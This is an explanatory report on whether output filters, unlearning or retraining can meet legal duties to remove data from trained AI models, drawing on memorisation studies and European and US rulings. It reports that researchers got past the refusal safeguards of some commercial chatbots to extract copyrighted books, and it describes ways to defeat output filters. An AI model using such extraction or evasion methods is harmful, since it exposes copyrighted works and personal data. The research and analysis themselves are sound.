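# Whether editing or filtering a trained AI model can satisfy legal duties to remove data

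## How training data shapes a model, and three legal duties to remove it

Developers build AI models by training them on large collections of text, images and other records. The law sometimes requires a developer to remove some of this material later, for instance because a person asks for their personal data to be erased, or because a regulator finds that the developer obtained the data by deceit. By then the model is usually finished and in use. The developer can easily delete the files from its disks, but this does not undo the changes that training on them made to the model.

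The surest remedy is retraining the model from scratch on a dataset from which the developer has removed the data in question. It is also the most expensive, so developers offer substitutes. A post-hoc edit is any change made to a finished model, or to the system around it, in place of retraining. One kind is an output filter, which is software around the model that blocks or alters certain prompts or answers. Another is machine unlearning, a family of methods that change the model itself so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Whether a court or regulator should accept a post-hoc edit depends partly on what the edit does to the model and partly on what the relevant law requires the developer to remove.

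### From documents to weights

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them. The weights are random when training starts, so the first predictions are random too.

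Training repeats a short cycle. The training program takes a batch of text from the dataset, runs the model to predict each next word from the words before it, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient. Finally it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

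new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on this batch

The cycle then repeats with the next batch. Training the largest recent language models takes around 10^26 calculations, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, and companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A face-recognition model is trained in much the same way on photographs, but with a different loss. Training typically adjusts the weights until the model produces similar lists of numbers for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

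Suppose that one document in the dataset is a web page with a person's phone number on it. The batch that included the page changed the weights by a tiny amount, once or perhaps a few times. That step is hard to recompute and reverse because it depended on the weights at that moment, which all the earlier batches had produced. Every later step then started from weights the page had already altered, and would have come out slightly differently without it. Chance also affects the result, since training samples and orders the data at random. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure in machine learning, describes measuring a single item's influence on a finished model as an open problem.

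A database record has an address, so an administrator can find the row, delete it, and search again to confirm that it is gone. In a model, whatever remains of one page is spread across many weights, which also carry the effects of countless other pages. *Forget Me Not?*, a law review article on unlearning and privacy by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, compares deletion to taking one drop of paint out of a finished mural. LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement* compares it to taking the butter out of a baked cake.

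Both comparisons are apt for removal, but they mislead because the paint and the butter are certainly there, while a model's limited capacity means it may have kept nothing recognisable of a given page. It may also have kept a passage almost word for word, which is called memorisation. And it can infer or fabricate details about a person that its training data never contained. The dataset shows only what the model might have kept. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that any assessment of what a model has stored must rest on the model itself.

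### Why retraining is the standard

Removed data does not influence a retrained model, because it was not used in any step that produced the new weights. A reliable record of the new dataset's contents is enough to show this, without interpreting the weights. There is no equally simple argument for any edit made after training.

Researchers have built the comparison into their definition of unlearning. In the version that Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, set out, A is the training procedure and D the full dataset, so that the original model is M = A(D). The data whose influence has to go is the forget set, D_f, and what is left is D_r. Retraining produces A(D_r). An unlearning method U starts from the finished model instead and produces U(M; D_f, D_r). Since training involves chance, two retraining runs on identical data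 give two different models, and so it would make no sense to demand that the unlearned model match "the" retrained one number for number. The definition compares probabilities. For every set B of possible resulting models, it requires that

Pr[U produces a model in B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retraining produces a model in B] + δ

and that the same hold with the two sides exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the results of the two procedures are statistically indistinguishable, and the method counts as exact unlearning. Anything looser is approximate unlearning. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, no outcome could be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

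For a large model, however, nobody can check this inequality directly. Marino and colleagues call the measurement computationally infeasible. It would require retraining many models for comparison, when the purpose of unlearning was to avoid retraining even one. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as trying to detect from the model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data.

Retraining has limits too. It removes only the data the developer has found. If the phone number appears on forty web pages and the developer removes thirty-nine of them, the new model may still reveal it. Hutson and colleagues argue that even a model that meets the retraining benchmark can retain correlations that shape how it represents a person, or that help someone re-identify them. Retraining also doesn't change the versions of the original model that other companies have adapted and redistributed,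 often without the developer's knowledge. Grasshoff and colleagues observe that personal data in the original can pass into any number of these derivatives.

### What retraining costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that it cost $490 million to train Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Training took about 246 million hours of computing on H100s, a widely used AI chip, or a little over 100 days on 100,000 chips running nonstop. The estimate is uncertain because it rests largely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague. Epoch AI calculated the cost once from chip rental prices and once from the depreciation of purchased hardware plus electricity, and got the same figure. But both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement does little to reduce the uncertainty.

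Newer models probably cost more to train. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's data also show runs becoming longer, by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year since 2020, although runs of more than about nine months are economically unattractive. A developer that agrees to retrain will therefore need months, and must decide whether to keep the old model in service meanwhile.

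Retraining can also be less prohibitive than these figures suggest. Most of a company's computing budget for research and development goes to experiments and unreleased models, which it need not repeat to run a known recipe on a slightly smaller dataset. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, out of some $5 billion in R&D computing. By late 2026 the largest developers were spending far more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. A developer with such a budget could bear the heavy expense of one retraining run after a serious violation. It could not retrain separately for every person who asks for erasure, since these requests arrive one by one and at any time.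 It could collect the requests and leave the data out of its next model, which would cost little extra but would make people wait.

LaLonde notes that a retrained model can also behave differently from its predecessor, and so may not fit the products built around the old one. The argument from cost is weaker for the many models that are far smaller than Grok 4. A company with a specialised face-recognition model, for example, can usually retrain it for a tiny fraction of these sums.

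### What each duty attaches to

The duty of erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 17, a person can in certain cases require a controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, to erase their data without undue delay. The duty can apply even if the controller collected the data lawfully, for instance when the person later withdraws consent. National supervisory authorities enforce it. A chatbot's answer that includes someone's phone number clearly contains personal data, but the duty applies to the model's weights only to the extent that they contain personal data too.

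The owner of the copyright in a song or a novel can prevent others from reproducing it, but anyone can use the facts and ideas in it. A court that finds infringement can forbid further copying and, in the United States, order the destruction of infringing copies. A developer may have made a copy in the training dataset, and the model may produce another in its output. Whether the weights are also a copy is much more contentious, and a court could order the deletion of the dataset without settling that question. As Marino and colleagues explain, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted their works out of text and data mining. This duty governs what goes into training, but leaves open what should happen to a finished model if the policy fails.

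Orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, have covered whatever a company derived from wrongly obtained data. The FTC acts under a general prohibition of "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the remedy is called algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion. LaLonde lists five cases, including those of Everalbum, a photo-storage company, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The reasoning is similar to that for making a fraudster hand over the profits. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". On that reasoning, the model is itself the gain, so it doesn't matter whether any photograph survives in the weights. LaLonde uses "disgorgement" only for removing the data and its effects from a model that is otherwise kept, and calls deleting the whole model "destruction", but adds that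 removal is so difficult that an order for disgorgement can in practice amount to an order for destruction.

None of these rules was written with retraining in mind. The Federal Trade Commission Act dates from 1914 and the present US copyright statute from 1976. Although the GDPR dates from 2016, Hutson and colleagues observe that privacy laws also assume data sits in discrete databases, where deletion is straightforward. The FTC's orders do address models, but they require deletion, which leaves room to argue about how they apply to a model the company has edited. Whether any of the three duties requires retraining is therefore a matter of interpretation. Grasshoff and colleagues contrast two readings of Article 17 of the GDPR. Juliussen and colleagues hold that a person can demand full retraining, because no other method has a theoretically proven guarantee. The French supervisory authority,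 the CNIL, holds that a controller may in principle refuse such a request because of the very high cost.

### Three cases

Three simplified cases show how much turns on the kind of duty.

**Case A.** A chatbot gives out the phone number of a private person in the EU. The number is correct and appeared on web pages in the training data. The chatbot produces it from its weights, without searching the web. The person asks the developer to erase the number.

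**Case B.** A chatbot reproduces a song's lyrics when a user asks for them. The developer had no licence, and the copyright owner sues. Copies of the lyrics are all over the web, on fan pages and in reviews, and many of them were in the training data.

**Case C.** A photo-storage company misleads its users about what it will do with their pictures and trains a face-recognition model on them. The FTC takes action. This case is loosely based on Everalbum.

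In each case the same four responses are available, though they amount to rather different things.

| Response | A: phone number | B: song lyrics | C: face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Block answers that contain the number | Block answers that closely match the lyrics | Refuse to identify the deceived users |
| Weight edit | Change the weights so that the model stops producing the number | Change the weights so that the model stops reciting the song | Change the weights to reduce the influence of the users' photos |
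| Retraining | Train again without the pages that carry the number | Train again without any copy of the lyrics that the developer can find | Train again on lawfully obtained photos only |
| Deletion of the model | Withdraw the chatbot's model altogether | Withdraw the chatbot's model altogether | Destroy the face-recognition model |

Most observers would find it excessive to delete a model that many millions of people use just to remove one phone number. Hutson and colleagues therefore argue that the severity of the measure should be proportionate to the risk for individuals and the extent of the violation. That principle helps only where the law leaves a choice of measures. If the weights in case A contain personal data and Article 17 applies to them, a filter does not remove that data, however small the remaining risk that someone will extract it.

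In case B, the developer must first define the forget set. This is difficult because a song can appear in many places in the dataset, and a list of exact copies will miss misquotations and partial quotations from which a model could still piece the text together. In case C, the FTC's complaint does not concern the model's output, and a face-recognition system need never display a training photograph. A filter could stop the system from identifying the deceived users, but the company would keep the accuracy it gained from their photographs and could go on selling it. Retraining would remove that advantage if the company also destroyed the old model and had enough lawfully obtained photographs to train a new one.

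## When a trained model counts as containing the data

A developer who receives an erasure request, or who loses a copyright case, may answer that the model does not contain the data at all. If that is true, the developer can delete the files from the training set and leave the model as it is, with no need for retraining or a post-hoc edit. The answer rests on three premises:

1. The duty applies only to things that contain the data.
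2. A finished model contains only weights, which record statistical patterns across the whole dataset and no individual item from it.
3. When a model outputs something from its training data, it composes the text afresh from those patterns and does not retrieve a stored copy.

It would follow that the duty ends at the training set, although the law could still regulate what the model outputs.

The premise about the duty is false for FTC orders, which cover a model regardless of what its weights retain. It is roughly true for erasure under the GDPR and for the destruction of infringing copies, although US courts can also order the destruction of articles used to make those copies. The premises about weights and outputs are factual claims, and researchers have tested both, mostly on books.

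### How researchers detect a memorised passage

Memorisation means that a model's weights hold text from its training data, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce that text with a prompt. Researchers use extraction as evidence of memorisation because nobody can simply read a passage off the weights. In the standard test, they take a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with the other 50 (about 37 words) exactly.

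A model that picks its words partly at random may complete the passage on one attempt and fail on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated how likely a model was to produce the exact continuation. The calculation multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn:

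P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Such products shrink quickly, so even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, P would be only about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if P was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in a thousand attempts. Anyone who has the weights and the text can compute P in a single pass, without generating the passage.

A model can predict some text it has never seen, so a test of memorisation needs a baseline for how often this happens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured one for OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training corpus. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the period its training data covers with 5,000 from later entries, which it should not have been able to memorise. For 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54 per cent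 of the older passages, but the later ones implied a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorisation. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the 0.04 per cent came from a single passage that turned out not to be new text.

Requiring an exact match causes the opposite error, since it misses a copy with two words changed. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that 2.57 per cent of Wikipedia sequences were extractable from the same OLMo model when small differences were allowed, compared with 1.42 per cent with exact matching.

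### Books in open-weight models

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, on 200 books from Books3. Several developers have used Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, for training. The researchers drew half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works connected with authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and recorded how much of the text lay in at least one extractable passage.

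The share of a book that Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised ranged from almost none to almost all. Overall, the model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of the sequences sampled from Books3, but extractable passages covered about 96.3 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table applies a stricter threshold, P of at least 1 per cent, to that book and to *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

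| Model | *Harry Potter*: share extractable | *Sandman Slim*: share extractable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the dataset is weak evidence that the model kept it. Results also differed between models of similar size from different companies. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, about 49.1 per cent of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9 per cent from DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 per cent from Qwen 2.5 72B. For most of the 200 books, less than 2 per cent was extractable even from Llama 3.1 70B. Famous books probably fare differently partly because the web has many copies of them and quotations from them.

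To check that the method was not counting lucky guesses, the researchers applied it to Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. In the book they examined most closely, Phi 4 completed only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. They also tested Llama on books published after its training ended. In one 2025 novel, no passage reached a P of even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

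The researchers also tried to recover a whole book, not just short passages. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and searched for its most probable continuation, 50 tokens at a time. The only other text they supplied was the chapter headings. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter*, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

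### Books in commercial models

Commercial models have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, and users cannot inspect their weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only nearly verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, to exclude coincidental matches.

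Researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with the initial request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers circumvented their safeguards. In most of the experiments on copyrighted books, they recovered 10 per cent or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after the training data of all four models ended, and could not get any of the models to continue it correctly.

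These percentages can't be used to rank the models because the settings differed between them. They also depend on the safeguards as well as the weights. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so it is unclear how much more of the book it had memorised. A high extraction figure for a commercial model is therefore strong evidence that its weights contain memorised text, but a low figure is only weak evidence that they don't.

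*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports an even more sweeping result, which is disputed. The researchers fine-tuned three large models (trained them a little further) on books by one author, then prompted them with plot summaries of other books and sampled 100 answers for each excerpt. They reported recovering up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure. The method counts a word as recovered if it falls within a match of five or more words in any of the answers, which may number 30,000 per book. A phrase as ordinary as "two cups on the table" would qualify. Cooper adds that the summaries may give away the book's wording, and that the researchers reported no control using text the models could not have memorised.

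Cooper co-wrote the studies of Llama and of the commercial models, and so is not neutral, but the Wikipedia comparison supports the objection to short matches. Cooper disputes only how much text was extracted, and accepts the longest matches in the experiment, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, as genuine extraction. The objection matters in practice because people considering copyright suits had asked Cooper about citing the 90 per cent figure as evidence.

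### What a reproduced passage proves about the weights

The premise that weights record only general patterns holds for most training text, but not all of it. The premise about outputs is harder to judge, because a model does compute every word afresh. But the information needed to reproduce a long passage has to come from the prompt, from chance or from the weights. A six-token prompt cannot supply the text of a 304-page book, and the comparisons with unseen text rule out chance. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, conclude that memorised content must be in the model's weights.

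Some lawyers accept this but still hesitate to call the model a copy. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI and co-wrote the Llama study, was unsure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for creating a copy on request. No experiment could settle that, since both descriptions fit the same measurements. A compressed file also contains no readable text and needs a program to restore the document, yet most people would say the document is in the file.

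The comparison with compression is misleading when extended to the whole dataset. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag objects to the idea that a model compresses its training data the way an MP3 file compresses a recording. The book results support this objection, because Llama 3.1 70B kept almost all of one book and almost none of another, whereas an MP3 encoder keeps a recognisable version of every song it processes. Whether a model contains a work depends on the model and the work, so a claimant needs evidence on both.

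### When weights are personal data

The best-known defence of the view that models contain no personal data is a July 2024 discussion paper from the Hamburg data protection authority. The authority argued that training breaks text into tokens and converts them into numbers that describe how tokens relate to one another. In its view, a fragment of a name carries no information about a particular person, and the links between fragments do not restore that information. It concluded that storing a language model is not processing of personal data, so a person cannot demand erasure from the model itself but can still assert rights over the system's inputs and outputs. The authority knew of extraction attacks, but argued that an output matching the training data does not prove storage and that an attack may take disproportionate effort.

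The book experiments show that the argument from fragments fails, at least as a general rule. If links between tokens can preserve a novel, they can also preserve a sentence about a person. The argument about effort is stronger, because European law treats data as anonymous if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national supervisory authorities, based its test on that standard. Under *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024), information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and can relate to a person even in encoded form. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data directly from the model and that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose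 or by accident. The assessment considers cost, time, available technology and who has access, so a published model must be more resistant to extraction than one that only a company's employees can use. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

In case A, where the chatbot gives out a phone number, the opinion suggests that the model contains the number. The chatbot produces it from its weights in response to an ordinary question, so the likelihood of obtaining it is not insignificant. An output filter would reduce the risk from queries, but the EDPB notes that such measures may leave the risk of direct extraction unchanged. Passing tests against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. A controller that cannot document its claim that the model is anonymous may be in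 breach for that reason alone, and the supervisory authority then decides which corrective powers to use.

In July 2026 the EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for consultation. The guidelines follow the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* in treating anonymity as relative, so the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that has better means of identifying people. A chatbot's weights could then be personal data for the developer, who can examine them directly, even if they are anonymous for a customer who can only send prompts. But a developer cannot rely on that difference if it is reasonably likely to pass the weights to someone who can identify the people concerned.

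Other parts of the draft make anonymity harder to claim. An identification technique counts as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, which is a demanding standard for a model trained on text about millions of people. The EDPB warns controllers against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try. It also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of such attacks, so a model that is anonymous today may not stay anonymous. The draft expressly does not interpret legal provisions that require erasure of the original data.

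According to Grasshoff and colleagues, France's CNIL accepts that a controller generally cannot identify a particular person inside a model, and allows the controller to refuse an erasure request if it demonstrates this. They warn that reading this exception broadly would create a loophole. This ground for refusal seems weakest in case A, where the person can supply the prompt, the answer and the number.

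AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended California's privacy act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting it. The definition thus depends on what a system can output, not on what its weights contain. A developer might therefore argue that a system with a reliable output filter falls outside the definition because it can no longer output the information. That argument is much weaker under the EDPB's test, which also considers direct extraction. The California act's right to deletion still covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and its definition of personal information still excludes much that is publicly available. A Californian whose number came from public web pages might therefore get no help from the act.

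### Two judgments on whether a model is a copy

In November 2025 two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model can be an infringing copy. The Regional Court in Munich decided a claim by GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI's chatbot had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they have learned from the whole training set and store no specific text. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It found that the lyrics were fixed in the weights and that this was a reproduction under German and EU copyright law. It did not matter that they were fixed as probabilities, because EU law covers copies "in any form" and it is enough that a technical device can make the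 work perceptible. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover the copies in the model, and it granted an injunction.

The English High Court held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, was not an "infringing copy" of the photo agency Getty Images' photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about outputs, and also its claim about training, for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still claimed that the model was an infringing copy, which Stability had imported and distributed. UK law defines an infringing copy as an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had been made in the UK. Getty argued that copying photographs to create the weights was enough, and did not contend that the weights stored them. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a set of weights can be an article, but held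 that an infringing copy must be a copy, which the weights were not because they had never stored or reproduced the photographs.

The two courts reached opposite outcomes, but their judgments conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular works nearly word for word, and it applied the general right of reproduction. The English court heard a claim that did not depend on the model containing the works, and it applied a rule about dealing in infringing articles. An English judge with evidence like GEMA's could find that a model stores a work without contradicting the *Getty* ruling, and a German court would have little reason to find a copy in a model from which nobody could recover the work. The courts' descriptions of weights are still in some tension, because the English judge regarded weights as the product of learned patterns, while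 the Munich court held that learned patterns can amount to a copy.

Neither ruling was final when issued. OpenAI's case was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. In December 2025, the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". On Getty's reading, a model could be an infringing copy even if it retained nothing of the photographs, so the appeal bears on whether the duty applies only to things that contain the data.

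The first two US decisions on training language models, in suits by authors against Anthropic and Meta, held that training can be fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Cooper and colleagues (2025) observe that courts have so far been unreceptive to the claim that a model is a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one. They argue that Llama 3.1 70B may still be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, because the law requires only that it incorporate a substantial amount of protected expression. Every download of the weights could then count as distributing the book. Fair use might still protect the developer, but the defence is harder to make for a company that gives away or sells the weights than for one that keeps them on its own servers.

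### A fact that the model infers

So far, the disputed text has been in the training data. Suppose the phone number in case A isn't on any web page. According to one page, a university's phone numbers consist of the switchboard number followed by the room number, and another page lists a particular lecturer's room. When a user asks for the lecturer's number, the chatbot combines the two facts and answers correctly.

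If a model infers a phone number that was not in its training data, the number is not memorised under the researchers' definition. Copyright law does not protect the number either, because it is a fact. AB 1008, however, covers systems that can output personal information and does not distinguish between recalled and inferred numbers.

The EDPB's draft guidelines treat such a case as inference. Under them, data fails the anonymity test if someone can use it to draw a conclusion about an identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests, and that does not follow from general knowledge or facts about the population at large. If nobody can trace how a system reached the conclusion, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the data, one derived from the full original dataset and one from the same dataset without anything relating to the person. If the conclusion follows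 only from the first version, it depends on that person's records. The chatbot could not work out the number without the page about the room, so the model would count as containing information about the lecturer even though the number was never in the dataset.

This is essentially the comparison that defines unlearning, and applying it strictly to a large model would also require retraining. The EDPB therefore allows a controller to show instead that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge. In one of its examples, someone infers that Connor likes green after learning that green is a popular colour, which is not a statement about Connor.

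An invented number would often be like Connor's colour. If the chatbot makes up a plausible number for the lecturer, and would have done so without any page about them, the weights hold nothing that removing the lecturer's data would change. The answer may still be inaccurate personal data, and the lecturer may have rights over it, but retraining would not fix it.

### Text that only rare prompts bring out

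A passage can also be in a model's weights and almost never appear in its output. If a model produces a passage with probability P on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. In their work on first principles, Cooper and colleagues set a baseline for *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. Against that baseline, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. For a passage with a P of 10⁻²¹, a 95 per cent chance of seeing it would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second.

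However, how often the model produces a passage depends on the prompt. About 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from the same model with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80 per cent was with 800 tokens. Someone who controls the weights can also search for the model's most probable continuations, which in some cases takes one attempt to find a passage that random sampling would produce once in a thousand attempts.

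Under the GDPR, it is fairly clear that text no feasible search would recover does not make a model personal data, because nobody is reasonably likely to obtain it. Copyright law is less settled. The Munich court relied on lyrics that the model produced in response to simple prompts, so it did not have to decide about text that is memorised but practically inaccessible. Cooper and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a copy may still matter to copyright law in a technical sense, though the risk of anyone reproducing it may be small.

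A phone number is harder to assess than a novel because it is far too short for the 50-token test, but one can still compare the probability of the real number with that of other possible numbers. Suppose seven digits are unknown, so a blind guess is right once in ten million attempts, and the chatbot gives the correct number once in a thousand. That is ten thousand times better than guessing, and good evidence that the number left a trace in the weights. Yet a user who asks a thousand times gets on average one correct answer and 999 wrong ones, and may be unable to tell which is correct. The EDPB considers a similar case, in which someone infers many salaries, only one of them reliably, and cannot tell which one. It concludes that this technique does not identify anybody. The developer, by contrast, can read the probabilities directly. If the real number ranks above all the others, the developer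 can find it even if the chatbot rarely gives it.

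## Alternatives to retraining and how they work

Suppose the developer in case A accepts that the model's weights contain the phone number and promises to remove it. The promise could mean that the web pages containing the number will no longer affect the model, that the model will no longer hold the number at all, even if it could learn or infer it from other pages, or merely that no user will see the number in an answer. A method can fully achieve one of these aims and do nothing for the others.

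### Documents, information and outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) distinguishes between removing training data and suppressing outputs. To remove data, a developer takes documents out of the dataset and retrains the model, or uses a method that approximates retraining, so that the documents no longer influence the weights. Suppression limits what users see and may leave that influence in place. Neither acts directly on information, because much of what a model can tell people is latent, meaning that it comes from patterns across many documents. A developer can delete a file about a person but has no way to identify all the other data from which the model might infer the same facts.

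Removing documents from a model's training data does not necessarily remove the information in them from the model. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so it resembles a model retrained without any unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the licensed images include people's own photographs of the character. Its developers could widen the forget set to cover those photographs, and then other cartoon mice, but they would lose a good deal that nobody had objected to. Personal data raises the same problem. If a user's prompt supplies a few facts about someone, a model may infer that person's state of health from what it learned about similar people, even if it was retrained without the person's own records.

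Suppression can block a model's answers without removing the skill it gained from the data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. The model gets better at mathematics in general. If the company then makes it refuse the problems in that dataset, it will appear to have forgotten them completely when tested on them, but it will keep the skill. A model retrained without that dataset would lack the skill unless the remaining data also taught it. Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment.

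Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, take nearly the opposite view. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is guaranteed not to reveal private facts about that person over a model that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts. The person in case A, who mainly wants strangers to stop calling, might well agree. But the guarantee would not stop the company in case C from profiting from its users' photographs, because it does so without displaying them. Technical arguments cannot settle which aim matters, because that depends on the harm the legal duty is meant to prevent.

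### Output filters

An output filter can check the user's prompt before the model receives it, the answer before the user receives it, or both. If the filter flags something, the system refuses to answer, removes the flagged words or has the model generate another answer.

The simplest filter is a block list. In case A, the developer stores the phone number and searches every answer for it. The program first has to strip spaces, hyphens and the country code from numbers, or a trivial change in formatting would defeat it. Even then, it will miss the number if the chatbot spells it out in words or splits it between two answers. If the developer blocks the person's name instead, the chatbot can no longer discuss anyone else who shares it.

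A classifier can catch wordings that nobody thought to list. It is a model, usually much smaller than the one it filters, trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text to score each prompt or answer. The system blocks everything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unwanted text but also blocks more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, though only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. That classifier screened training data, but the same trade-off applies to answers. Classifiers are also better suited to categories than to individuals. A classifier can learn what a private phone number looks like, but the text of an answer doesn't show whether the person concerned has asked for erasure.

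For case B, the developer could use similarity matching. A program splits the song's lyrics into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores them in an index. It then splits each answer the same way and counts the matching runs. If a user gets the chatbot to change every eighth word, no run matches and the filter finds nothing. Shorter runs would catch that copy but would also flag ordinary phrases. Some systems instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. These systems can detect a paraphrase, but they may also flag a review of the song. Bogen and colleagues argue that no program can fully reproduce the test that US courts apply, which is whether two works are "substantially similar", because that judgment is subjective and varies from work to work. A filter also cannot reliably distinguish an infringing copy from a lawful parody.

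Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still generating it, so a filter may have to work on unfinished text. Before the model picks each word, the filter can set the probability to zero for any candidate that would complete a blocked sequence of words.

These filters don't change the model's weights, so anything the model memorised is still there. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter, so filters are useless for models whose weights the developer has published. A filter may even add a copy of the data because, as Bogen and colleagues observe, the system may need to keep the information to recognise it. The developer could store a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, instead of the phone number. But an attacker who obtains the hash and knows the area code can hash all ten million seven-digit numbers in seconds and find the match.

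Alkhatib and colleagues want to provide a statistical guarantee for controls on outputs. They build on conformal prediction, in which a developer scores a model's performance on a set of test examples and uses the scores to choose a threshold. The method then guarantees that the error rate on new examples will be no higher than a chosen limit, regardless of how the model works inside. A judge could easily understand a guarantee that at most one answer in a thousand will reveal private data. But the guarantee holds only if the new examples statistically resemble the test examples, which may be true of ordinary users' prompts but isn't true of prompts from someone trying to extract private data.

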